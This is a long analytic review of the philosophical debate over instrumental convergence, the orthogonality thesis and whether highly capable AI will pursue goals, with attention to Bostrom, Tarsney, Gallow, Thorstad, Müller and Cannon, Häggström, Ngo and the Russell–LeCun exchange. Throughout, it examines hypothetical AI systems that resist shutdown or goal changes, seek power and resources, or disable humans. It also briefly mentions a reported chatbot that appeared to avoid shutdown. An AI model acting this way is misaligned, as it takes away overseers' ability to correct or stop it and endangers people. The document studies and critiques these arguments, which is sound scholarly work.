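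Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips is a good reply to some examples like this, but an agent that must achieve its goal right now has little time to recount.

The best reply to Sharadin is that many goals are open-ended. Someone who wants to calculate the decimals of pi can always use more computers. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. He adds that pursuing extreme amounts of resources is typically harder than pursuing moderate amounts and can go wrong in more devastating ways, so it may not be the better choice even for an agent with an open-ended goal.

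The first answer is a fair objection to a thesis about almost any goal, but it offers little reassurance if developers give their systems open-ended goals. The second answer is weaker than it looks. Suppose a modest plan will certainly produce 1,000 digits of pi, while an attempt to take over every computer on Earth has a 1% chance of producing a million digits and otherwise produces none. The takeover has the higher expected output, 10,000 digits, so an agent that values every digit equally should attempt it, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail.

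Some philosophers hold instead that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. If the goal is to number every grain of sand, counting one more grain improves the fit. Sharadin points out that having more resources doesn't by itself improve the fit, unless the goal is about resources. But buying a train ticket to the coast clearly promotes the goal of seeing the sea, even though the purchase doesn't by itself improve the fit either. Sharadin anticipates this kind of reply and says it brings back the question of what baseline to use when saying that an action makes success more likely. That seems right, so his case depends mainly on the comparison between extreme and moderate resources.

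### Whether an agent would protect its goal

Bostrom also expects agents to keep their final goals unchanged. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, rejects this. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that wants to make paperclips can take every means to that goal until it stops wanting them, and after that it no longer has a goal that requires those means. There seems to be no moment at which giving up the goal makes the agent instrumentally irrational, just as a runner who loses interest in marathons isn't irrational to stop training.

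One reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, on the forum LessWrong, is that AI systems may well have preferences of a kind that protect themselves. The reply gives a formula for them:

E[Σ V_t0(s_t)]

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, and V_t0 is how the agent, at the start, values states. The agent judges every future state by its present values, whatever its values will be by then. Suppose engineers offer to make a paperclip maximizer want thumbtacks from tomorrow, and it expects to make 100 paperclips if it refuses and 10 if it accepts. By its present values, accepting is worse because it means 90 fewer paperclips. The reply gives several reasons to expect systems that judge the future this way, among them that human beings roughly do so and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that doesn't.

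Gallow's results also support Bostrom here. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about, so we should treat them as a random selection from all possible desires. In one of his cases, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change her desires so that she will choose a. She might care about the change itself, so there are three possible results: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If the value she puts on each result is an independent draw from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favorite, and she has a 2/3 chance of keeping her desires.

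The timing argument seems right about an agent that simply loses a goal, but it is less convincing about an agent deciding whether to allow a change, because that agent still has the old goal when it decides. The paperclip maximizer that accepts the engineers' offer is choosing the worse way to get something it still wants.

### When power is worth seeking

Goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds any general support for. If Sia's desires are random, then in any single decision between two options she is equally likely to prefer either. She might, for example, want only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay that. Gallow also finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, and options that allow her more choices later.

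The bias toward more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival, as an example from Gallow shows. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a 1-in-6 chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Suppose she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others begin with a round of roulette. Other things being equal, a Sia with random desires will therefore probably play.

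Tarsney defends the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, in a limited sense. A lottery here is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about every lottery that it could bring about in the other, and some more. Tarsney proves that an expected utility maximizer with random goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power. If the wider set of lotteries extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the situation with more power.

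Survival fits this definition fairly well. A dead agent can't affect anything, whereas a living agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. This is an idealization, since an idle machine still uses electricity. Suppose a fence will stay white if someone switches the agent off, but the agent can paint it blue if it stays on. Half of all random agents prefer blue and will stay on. The other half prefer white and can get it either way, so in Tarsney's model they choose at random whether to stay on. The chance that a random agent stays on is therefore 3/4.

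Gallow would get a slightly different number, because he lets Sia care about everything that happens. A white fence with Sia on and a white fence with Sia off are then different results, and she might prefer the second. If the strengths of her desires for the three results are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that she stays on is 2/3. If the fence would turn blue whatever she did after staying on, she would have no further choice to make, and the chance would fall to 1/2.

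So Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than they seem to. Both find that random agents favor having more options. Tarsney's definition doesn't rank the options in the roulette case, because each offers lotteries the other doesn't. A player who agrees to one round can no longer be certain of surviving, and someone who takes the safe option can't go on playing. Gallow and Tarsney still differ over what agents care about. If Sia cares only about the color of the fence, as an agent with a simple outcome-directed goal might, she loses nothing by staying on.

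Gallow also objects that results like this can be trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are birthday candles that can be had without giving anything up, and we don't expect robots to collect them. Tarsney replies that the results cover more than this kind of power. If one situation extends an agent's options in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would accept a small enough risk to get into it.

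This is probably the best reply to Gallow, but it has a serious limit that Tarsney also points out. Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so the definition doesn't say which gives more power. Counting options is not a substitute. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can go up or down, and its choice affects the probabilities of three outcomes:

- Going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.
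- Going down gives a choice between 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Going down offers two lotteries and going up offers one, but the middle lottery is never the best. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, and one with the opposite preference will go down and take the last lottery. An agent with random preferences is therefore equally likely to go either way.

Tarsney expects convergence to be better at predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every lottery available, so no alternative could offer it anything more. This helps the risk argument at the point that matters most, when an AI could take over, but it is less useful for predicting what a weaker system would do before then.

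### Competing goals

Thorstad's bank robbery example concerns the last condition on the list, that no competing goal outweighs the benefit. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies this condition to shutdown, arguing that staying on might serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. Suppose the agent in the table also values respecting its engineers' wishes, with a utility of 1. Allowing shutdown is then worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, while resisting is still worth 0.9. The argument is stronger when the agent's continued operation would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would badly set back many goals.

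Even an AI with a strong interest in power may stop far short of causing a catastrophe. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

Defenders of the risk argument can reply that people and states already have these scruples, whereas a machine will have them only if something puts them there. Omohundro's chess robot had no qualms about murder because its utility function didn't include murder. A machine may also have a scruple that is too weak. Thorstad calls one version of this problem "rapid swamping". An agent might value humanity's survival at a million and each paperclip at 1. It would protect humanity until it found a way to destroy us that produced more than a million extra paperclips.

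Thorstad doesn't deny that such an agent is possible. He accepts that AI systems will probably have somewhat undesirable goals, but notes that an agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also count as misaligned. An argument for catastrophe has to show that the agent will care far too little about humanity, or far too much about something else. The instrumental convergence thesis can't establish how much an agent values different things, because it is supposed to hold for almost any goal.

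### The condition that both sides grant

These disputes are almost never about the first condition on the list, that the system has a goal. Gallow asks why Sia couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it. He calls this a fair concern, but sets it aside and grants that she has desires. Thorstad notes that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that AI systems have goals and optimize for them, says this may not be obvious, and then pursues a different objection. Carlsmith makes agency a separate premise.

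Tarsney explicitly rules out systems without goals. The proofs assume that a random agent has zero probability of giving every outcome the same utility, because a system that did so would have "in effect, no final goals" and doesn't seem to be a genuine agent. Tarsney notes that other formal power-seeking theorems start from an agent that already maximizes a sum of rewards, or that training has shaped to do so.

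This is a reasonable way to study agents, but it means none of these results applies to the predictor in the table. In Tarsney's strongest theorem, an agent is almost certain to choose greater power, but the predictor could output the proof without having any reason to choose power. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on whether future AI systems will want anything and, if so, what.

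## Whether the argument uses intelligence in two senses

Some critics think the risk argument equivocates on "intelligence", meaning that it uses the word in different senses in different premises. An argument that does this can fail even if its premises are true. For example, a bank is a safe place to keep money, and a river has two banks, but it doesn't follow that a river has two safe places to keep money, because "bank" means something different in each premise.

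The argument might, for instance, use "intelligence" first for the ability to work out how to achieve goals and then for the pursuit of goals. Müller and Cannon, who bring the most detailed charge of equivocation, think instead that it uses the word both for an intelligence that can question its goals and for one that only serves them.

### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon's version of the risk argument has two premises, the orthogonality thesis and a claim about losing control. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

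The premise about control relies on general intelligence, the kind that people have. Bostrom's superintelligence would out-think people in nearly every domain, and it is easy to believe that we would struggle to control something like that. The orthogonality premise relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal without reflecting on the goal itself. With both meanings written in, the argument becomes:

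1. AI with superhuman general intelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

If the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, its conclusion does not follow. Replying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because what is true of a part may be false of the whole. The rest of general intelligence might rule out goals that the instrumental part could serve, just as a taxi driver can refuse to go somewhere the engine could take the car.

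Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If it always means general intelligence, the orthogonality premise becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that this wastes their life, and a superintelligent AI should be at least as capable of that thought.

If "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence, the premise about control is doubtful. Chess programs already play far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To be dangerous, a chess program would have to take account of things outside the game, such as its power supply. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide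 to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child makes a similar shift by deciding that the point is for both of them to have fun, and letting the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine that could make such shifts would have general intelligence, and they see no reason why it couldn't question its goals too.

Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. They list fourteen thoughts it might have. On the standard picture, they say, four of these are accessible to it: it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, it can't win if someone turns it off, dominating the world would improve its chances, and killing everyone would too. The other ten are supposed to be inaccessible, including the thoughts that it is responsible for its actions, that keeping a promise is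 better than breaking one, and that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary and ask why a machine that can recognize that a bank robbery is relevant to a board game can't recognize that suffering is relevant too.

### Reflecting with the goals one already has

Häggström replies that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon had mentioned four ways in which a superintelligent agent might end up keeping or following a terrible goal, and he answers each:

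- It might be unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out, since a superintelligence by definition has all the relevant cognitive abilities that people have.
- It might be able to reflect but not do so. He expects it to reflect a good deal on its instrumental goals. How often it would reflect on its final goals is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
- It might reflect but never revise its final goals. This is roughly his own view, with some exceptions.
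- It might revise its goals but not act on the new ones. He says this contradicts the meaning of "goal", because an AI's goal is what it acts towards achieving.

He expects few revisions because an agent can compare goals only by the standard of its present goal. A paperclip maximizer would therefore turn down an offer to make it want thumbtacks. In one exception, a more powerful AI promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer agrees because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

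Häggström also separates two meanings of "accessible". A claim may be accessible to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the machine can also conclude that it is. AlphaGo+++ can consider any claim we can, but greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He suggests that "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false for AlphaGo+++, because for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, negative utility means winning fewer games.

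That seems an odd account of what moral words mean, since a burglar who admits that burglary is wrong doesn't mean that it is bad for burglars. Häggström gives a better answer later in the paper, where he says that AlphaGo+++ could accept that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering and do it anyway because it cares only about winning.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* develops this answer. The orthogonality thesis makes intelligence independent of final goals, but not of moral understanding. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone else and have no interest in following them. This also makes the line between the two lists look less arbitrary. The four accessible thoughts are all about how to win. A machine that cares only about winning could understand all fourteen thoughts, but most of the other ten would give it no reason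 to do anything.

Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He also admits that one of his replies is somewhat circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't discover a worthier goal and switch to it, and Häggström answered that a machine that would switch was never really a paperclip maximizer. That answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the view he is defending.

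Moral internalism is the claim that moral judgments necessarily motivate whoever makes them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted it or leaned towards it. Dung thinks it offers little protection even if it is true, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist can say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

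Müller and Cannon are probably right that a machine able to think of robbing a bank to win at Go could also understand ethics. But they don't show that understanding ethics would change what the machine was trying to do, so their charge that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses mostly fails. The argument can use the instrumental sense throughout, as long as that sense includes the ability to look for means beyond the board.

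### Whether there is a goal to question

Häggström defines a goal as what an AI acts towards achieving, so it is true by definition that an AI with a goal will pursue it. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but the definition doesn't establish whether a particular AI has a goal.

Häggström's claim that all intelligence is instrumental also leaves open whether an intelligent system has goals of its own. He says he would be hard-pressed to name an aspect of intelligence that would not be "in service of one goal or another". But the goal need not belong to the system, just as Armstrong's oracle could serve a paperclip maximizer and a paperclip minimizer equally well. Häggström also remarks in passing that it is open to debate whether humans have final goals. If they might not, we can't assume that anything as intelligent as a human must have one.

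Müller and Cannon ask whether an intelligent system would question its goal. A different worry is that the argument infers from a system's ability that it pursues goals, when it may have no goal to question. However general its intelligence, a system able to reason about chessboards, power supplies and moral philosophy could still do nothing except answer questions. Rebutting Müller and Cannon's charge therefore does not show that capable systems pursue goals.

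They come close to this issue near the end of their paper, where they consider repairing the risk argument by supposing that an AI could know what is right without being moved to do it, and add that it "may lack motivation altogether". They ask whether superintelligent AI without motivation is possible and whether it would be an existential risk, but leave both questions unanswered.

A paperclip maximizer lacks moral motivation, but it is dangerous because it has another motive. An AI with no motivation at all would have no reason to resist being switched off or to gather resources. People could still use its plans to do terrible things, which is closer to the danger Müller and Cannon accept in their conclusion, that people could design or use highly capable instrumental AI badly.

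Whether such a system is possible is now partly an engineering question. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his team at LawZero are working on what he calls "Scientist AI". Fortune (2026) reports that it would give truthful answers and have no goals of its own. Dung defends the orthogonality thesis but allows that capable systems without goals could exist. Dung notes an argument that systems cannot have goals if they are trained purely by supervised learning, which teaches them to reproduce correct answers from examples. If that argument is right, Dung accepts, the case for expecting dangerous goals might not apply to those systems.

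### Being smart and wanting something

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the distinction between ability and pursuit to a wide audience. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal" and calls the goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that people who expect clever robots to depose their masters are projecting the psychology of ambitious male primates onto machines.

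Pinker's definition of intelligence is close to Bostrom's, and his claim about goals is close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom concludes that we can't rely on intelligence to give a machine good goals, and Pinker concludes that we needn't expect it to give a machine a desire for domination. Both conclusions follow. But Bostrom worries that machines will want something else for which power would be useful, not that they will want domination for its own sake. Pinker's sentence answers this worry only if it means that a machine might want nothing at all.

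Pinker's own examples don't go that far. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he suggests that a designed intelligence could be like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. A shmoo doesn't want to dominate anyone, but it does want something. If it wants people to eat it, it has a reason to avoid being eaten by wolves first.

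In the same article, Pinker argues that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam wouldn't flood a town. He says the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence. Skill at balancing goals will save the town only if protecting the townspeople is one of the machine's goals, and on Pinker's account its intelligence doesn't determine whether it has that goal.

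Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored it. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve such an instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

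The last step is weak because, as *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* points out, the fact that evolution produces a survival instinct does not imply that nothing else can. If people set goals for machines, those goals might give the machines reasons to survive.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made this point against LeCun, arguing that a robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Russell and several other researchers argued about it in the comments. The LessWrong post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves those comments.

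Russell described a small Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions step by step and each action affects what state comes next and what reward the agent receives. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human being may switch it off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose that coffee is worth 1, that the chance of being switched off is p, and that pressing the button is free and always works. Then

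EU(leave the human alone) = 1 − p

EU(press the button) = 1

Pressing is better whenever p is above zero. If p is 0.001, the robot disables a person to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 100%, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a hatred of people.

Zador objected that killing people is risky, because they may retaliate. If pressing the button carries a 2% chance that someone destroys the robot first, the robot should press it only if p is above 0.02. Russell answered that this changes the problem. Russell needed only one example to show that a machine can have reason to disable people without an instinct for survival or domination, but an example in which pressing the button carries no risk doesn't show what a real robot would do. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch. That would spare the human, but as Russell noted,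 the robot would still be resisting shutdown.

LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing the number of links users click. Russell took this as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into powerful systems. Summing up the discussion, Bengio thought the main question was whether people could give machines the right values.

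By then nearly everyone was arguing about which objectives machines would have and how easily people could correct them, while taking for granted that machines would pursue objectives. Russell's argument openly depends on this assumption, since he says that a machine has a reason to preserve itself "if you give it any goal whatsoever". The best policy in his model is a fact about the model, and a program could calculate it, print "press the button", and stop without carrying it out.

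The debate reached this issue in one late exchange. Russell said his concern covered any system that optimizes a fixed, known objective, which in his view included nearly all AI systems of the time. LeCun answered that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". Developers train a system in advance to optimize an objective, he said, and it then carries out its task without regard to that objective. Russell did not answer this in the published thread.

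LeCun's description of the field is out of date, since developers now build agents that book flights and write code. His distinction still matters, because a training procedure can optimize an objective without producing a system that pursues it. The distinction is also a much better reply to Russell than the article's point about evolution, which Russell had already answered.

Much the same argument continues in 2026. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay published by Human Progress, Maarten Boudry objects that the instrumental convergence thesis treats AI too much like an evolved organism. He argues that properly designed systems have goals that are "conditional and externally controlled". Such systems would still have goals, so the disagreement is again about which goals.

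Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, whether Anthropic's chatbot Claude has a survival instinct. Hinton answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize that it needs to survive. This is plausible for an agent, but a subgoal is a step towards some further goal, and the ability to create subgoals doesn't supply that further goal. Hinton had been talking about an experiment in which a chatbot appeared to try to avoid being shut down. The chatbot had been told to promote renewable energy at all costs, so its goal came from its instructions.

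### A version of the argument that is valid

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The risk argument often fails this test even when "intelligence" means the same thing throughout. Suppose every superintelligent AI ever built writes out plans on request and then halts. Intelligence could still be compatible with any goal, and agents with most goals could still have reason to seek resources, but none of these AIs would seek them.

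Müller and Cannon's version still seems to face this problem, even though its first premise includes the claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control. They support that claim by saying that it is hard to control entities more intelligent than we are. This reason is persuasive for an entity that is trying to do something, but much less so for a program that writes a plan and halts, however good the plan is.

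One more premise closes the gap. In the version below, "highly capable" means extremely good at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and nothing else:

1. Developers will build highly capable AI.
2. Highly capable AI will pursue final goals about how the world turns out.
3. If highly capable AI pursues goals like that, some of it will pursue goals that give too little weight to human beings.
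4. Any highly capable AI that pursues goals of that dangerous kind will seek survival and resources at humanity's expense.
5. So some highly capable AI will seek survival and resources at humanity's expense.

This argument is valid, but it would not be without premise 2, the pursuit premise. In the example of the programs that halt, the other premises are true and the conclusion is false. The orthogonality thesis gives some support to premise 3 by removing one reason to expect good goals, and the instrumental convergence thesis gives some support to premise 4, but neither supports premise 2. To reach a conclusion about catastrophe, the argument would also need a premise that the AI is powerful enough to succeed.

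So the risk argument is incomplete, but adding the premise that AI will pursue goals can make it valid without using "intelligence" in two senses. The argument equivocates if someone omits that premise, supports premise 1 with evidence of better forecasting and planning, and then relies on a definition like Omohundro's to conclude that such AI must pursue goals. In that case, "intelligence" refers to skill when the evidence is presented and to the pursuit of goals in the conclusion.

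Häggström notes that the argument's conclusion is about risk, so nobody has to be certain of the premises. Suppose, purely for illustration, that premise 1 has a probability of 0.9, and that premises 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four are true is then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.09

or 9%. If the probability of the pursuit premise is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the result falls to 1.8%, even though the estimates for the other three premises haven't changed.

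## The premise that capable AI will pursue goals, and who argues for it

Two people who assign the pursuit premise probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 may agree completely. The first may be estimating the probability that every highly capable AI system will pursue goals, and the second the probability that at least one will. They might also mean different things by "goals". A chess engine has a goal in some sense, but not one that would lead it to protect its power supply.

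### From "could" to "must"

The premise has at least four versions, from weakest to strongest:

- "Could": some highly capable AI systems could pursue goals of the kind to which instrumental convergence applies.
- "Some will": people will build some highly capable systems that pursue such goals.
- "Most will by default": most highly capable systems will pursue such goals unless their developers deliberately prevent it.
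- "Must": any system above some level of capability will pursue such goals, whatever its developers do.

It is hard to deny that capable AI could pursue goals. People are fairly capable and pursue goals, and it is hard to see why no machine could do the same. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis already accepts this possibility, because the thesis implies that very intelligent agents with all sorts of goals are possible.

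The claim that capable AI must pursue goals is far stronger than the claim that it will, and one can take AI risk seriously without believing the stronger claim. Tarsney, for instance, leaves it open but thinks people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic systems.

The order of strength is only rough, because neither "most will by default" nor "must" implies that any AI system will ever pursue a goal. "Most will by default" could be true even if every developer prevented it, and "must" applies only to sufficiently capable systems, which people might never build.

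### What each conclusion about risk requires

The weaker premise that capable AI could pursue goals is enough to conclude that AI might in principle destroy humanity. That is a reason to think before building something, but it doesn't establish whether anyone is likely to build a dangerous system.

The premise that some capable AI systems will pursue goals is enough to conclude that there is a serious risk, provided that a few agents could do the damage. Carlsmith (2021) argues for a similar conclusion in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. His argument requires only that some AI systems seek power, and their efforts can add up to a catastrophe "in aggregate" even if no single system could have caused it.

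Goal pursuit could be rare and still be likely to turn up somewhere. Suppose developers build 300 highly capable systems, each with a 1% chance of pursuing a goal of the relevant kind. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one system does so is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

They may not be independent, though. If the 300 systems are all copies of one model, probably either all or none of them will pursue goals, and the probability stays close to 1%.

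Weakening the premise from "most" to "some" also means that the rest of the argument has to prove more. Among thousands of agents, it is enough for one to care too little about human beings, but if people build only one agent, the argument has to show that this particular agent cares too little. That agent would also have to overcome other people's AI systems. Carlsmith expects AI systems that plan in pursuit of objectives to appear alongside many that don't, and he thinks the others may help people manage the danger.

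Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that catastrophe is "the default outcome" needs more than this. He could derive it from the premise that most capable AIs will pursue goals by default, or from the premise that some will, together with the claim that one agent could usually defeat everyone else.

The claim that capable AI must pursue goals matters most to people who hope to avoid the danger by building AI without goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, write that leading AI companies are "increasingly focused on building generalist AI agents", and they propose Scientist AI as a possible safer path. They can accept that some capable AI will pursue goals, given where the companies are heading, but their proposal could not work if all capable AI must do so.

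The title of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a much stronger claim. "Anyone" includes a developer trying to build a harmless oracle, so the claim depends on something close to "must pursue goals", at least for superintelligent systems built with methods like today's.

Some bad outcomes don't depend on the pursuit premise, which is about goals that make power useful as a means. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes three ways in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as ours) might end up with too much power. It might seek power as a means to other goals, seek power for its own sake, or acquire power without aiming at it. An AI that played the stock market brilliantly without understanding its effect on society could become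 powerful in this last way. People might also hand power over to AI.

### The kind of goal the argument needs

Ngo applies instrumental convergence reasoning only to agents with "final goals large-scale enough to benefit from these instrumental goals". The goal must aim at an outcome and extend beyond the task at hand, and no other commitment can outweigh it.

Suppose an AI system dispatches delivery vans. If it aims only to apply the dispatch rules correctly at each moment, its goal is not outcome-directed, and it has no reason to care whether the parcels arrive. Suppose instead that it aims to deliver as many parcels as possible before a deadline H hours away. It can deliver 100 parcels an hour with the vans it has, or spend the first 6 hours acquiring more vans and then deliver 200 an hour:

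Deliver immediately: 100 × H

Acquire vans first: 200 × (H − 6)

Acquiring vans is better only if the deadline is more than 12 hours away. With 10 hours left, the system would deliver 1,000 parcels by starting immediately and 800 by acquiring vans first. With 100 hours left, the totals are 10,000 and 18,800. The system is equally skilled in both cases, but only the more distant deadline gives it a reason to acquire resources.

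A short deadline offers less protection against a more capable system. If the dispatcher could get the extra vans in 1 hour instead of 6, acquiring them would be worthwhile whenever it had more than 2 hours left. Russell's coffee robot had a reason to disable a person just to complete a single errand. So a goal that ends with the task limits what an agent can gain from power, but it may not stop the agent from seeking power.

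A commitment not to take vans without permission could also outweigh the extra parcels, as Thorstad's scruples outweigh the money from a bank robbery.

Ngo describes the agents he has in mind through six traits:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of behavior, including long ones.
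- Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects far away and far in the future.
- Coherence: all of its parts work toward the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Each trait comes in degrees, so a system can fall short of full agency in many ways. Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator is somewhat consequentialist, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. A system that learned everything from abstract third-person data might model the world superbly without representing itself in that model. An oracle could lack either planning or consequentialism.

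Even a system with all six traits might not seek power. Ngo gives the example of a highly agentic AI whose goal is to remain subordinate to humans.

With these conditions included, "some will" becomes a substantial prediction that people will build highly capable AI systems that act to bring about outcomes beyond the task at hand, adapt when circumstances change, and have no other commitment strong enough to keep them from seeking survival and resources.

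### Who stipulates, who assumes and who argues

An author can stipulate the premise by defining AI so that anything without a goal doesn't count. An author can assume it, by discussing only agents or by giving the machine in an example a goal. Or an author can argue for it, by giving a reason to expect that real systems will pursue goals. The main texts, including Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, divide like this:

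| Text | Deciding words | What the author does | Version needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2008 | "attempting to accomplish some goal" | Stipulates | "Must", by definition |
| Bostrom, 2012 | "Suppose that an agent has some final goal" | Assumes | None, for the theses themselves |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "the default outcome" | Mostly assumes | "Most will by default", or "some will" if one agent is enough |
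| Russell, 2019 | "Suppose we ask some future superintelligent system to pursue" | Assumes | "Some will" |
| Ngo, 2020 | "It's not yet clear that AGIs will be this type of agent" | Argues, with doubts | Between "some will" and "most will by default" |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | "there will be strong incentives to do so" | Argues | "Some will" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | "If Anyone Builds It" | Argue | Close to "must" |

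The table's wording for Omohundro comes from his definition of an intelligent system in his 2008 talk. He adds, "I don't care what the goal is", and he doesn't mind how engineers build the system. But his definition excludes every system without a goal, so the argument is less general than these remarks make it sound.

In a later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he applies the drives to "any system which is trying to accomplish something", including companies, insect hives and bacteria. By that standard, the drives come from trying to accomplish something, and intelligence only makes a system better at acting on them. A superintelligent oracle that isn't trying to accomplish anything therefore does not have them.

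Other writers can easily leave out the definition when they summarize the argument. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe Omohundro's claim as being about "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". A reader who saw only that phrase would think Omohundro had shown something about oracles too. In the next sentence they write about "powerful autonomous systems", which fits his argument better.

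Bostrom makes a similar shift in his 2012 paper. The orthogonality thesis is about "possible artificial intellects" in the abstract but "possible agents" in the official statement. An oracle is an intellect, but without a goal it isn't an agent. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation then assumes an agent with a final goal. This is legitimate in a paper about agents, and he needs the premise that capable AI will pursue goals only when he draws conclusions about superintelligence in general.

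Bostrom's 2014 book offers some support for the premise. Carlsmith cites it in connection with the idea that even a system that only predicts events or provides information might do better by planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. This argument supports the premise only in part, because a system could plan its own calculations without wanting anything to happen outside them.

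Russell's example in *Human Compatible*, which Thorstad quotes, is a superintelligent system that people ask to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the biomedical research and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumor, because this is the fastest way to run the trials. The goal comes from the request ("we ask"), and the word "pursue" adds the assumption that the system will act on it. A system that responded only by listing promising compounds would not have given anyone a tumor.

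Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which replied that it would not consider infecting people and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad argues that a modern system need not interpret its instructions as crudely as the system in Russell's case does. The reply is weaker evidence about whether GPT-4o pursues goals, since a chatbot can describe what it would do without being disposed to do anything.

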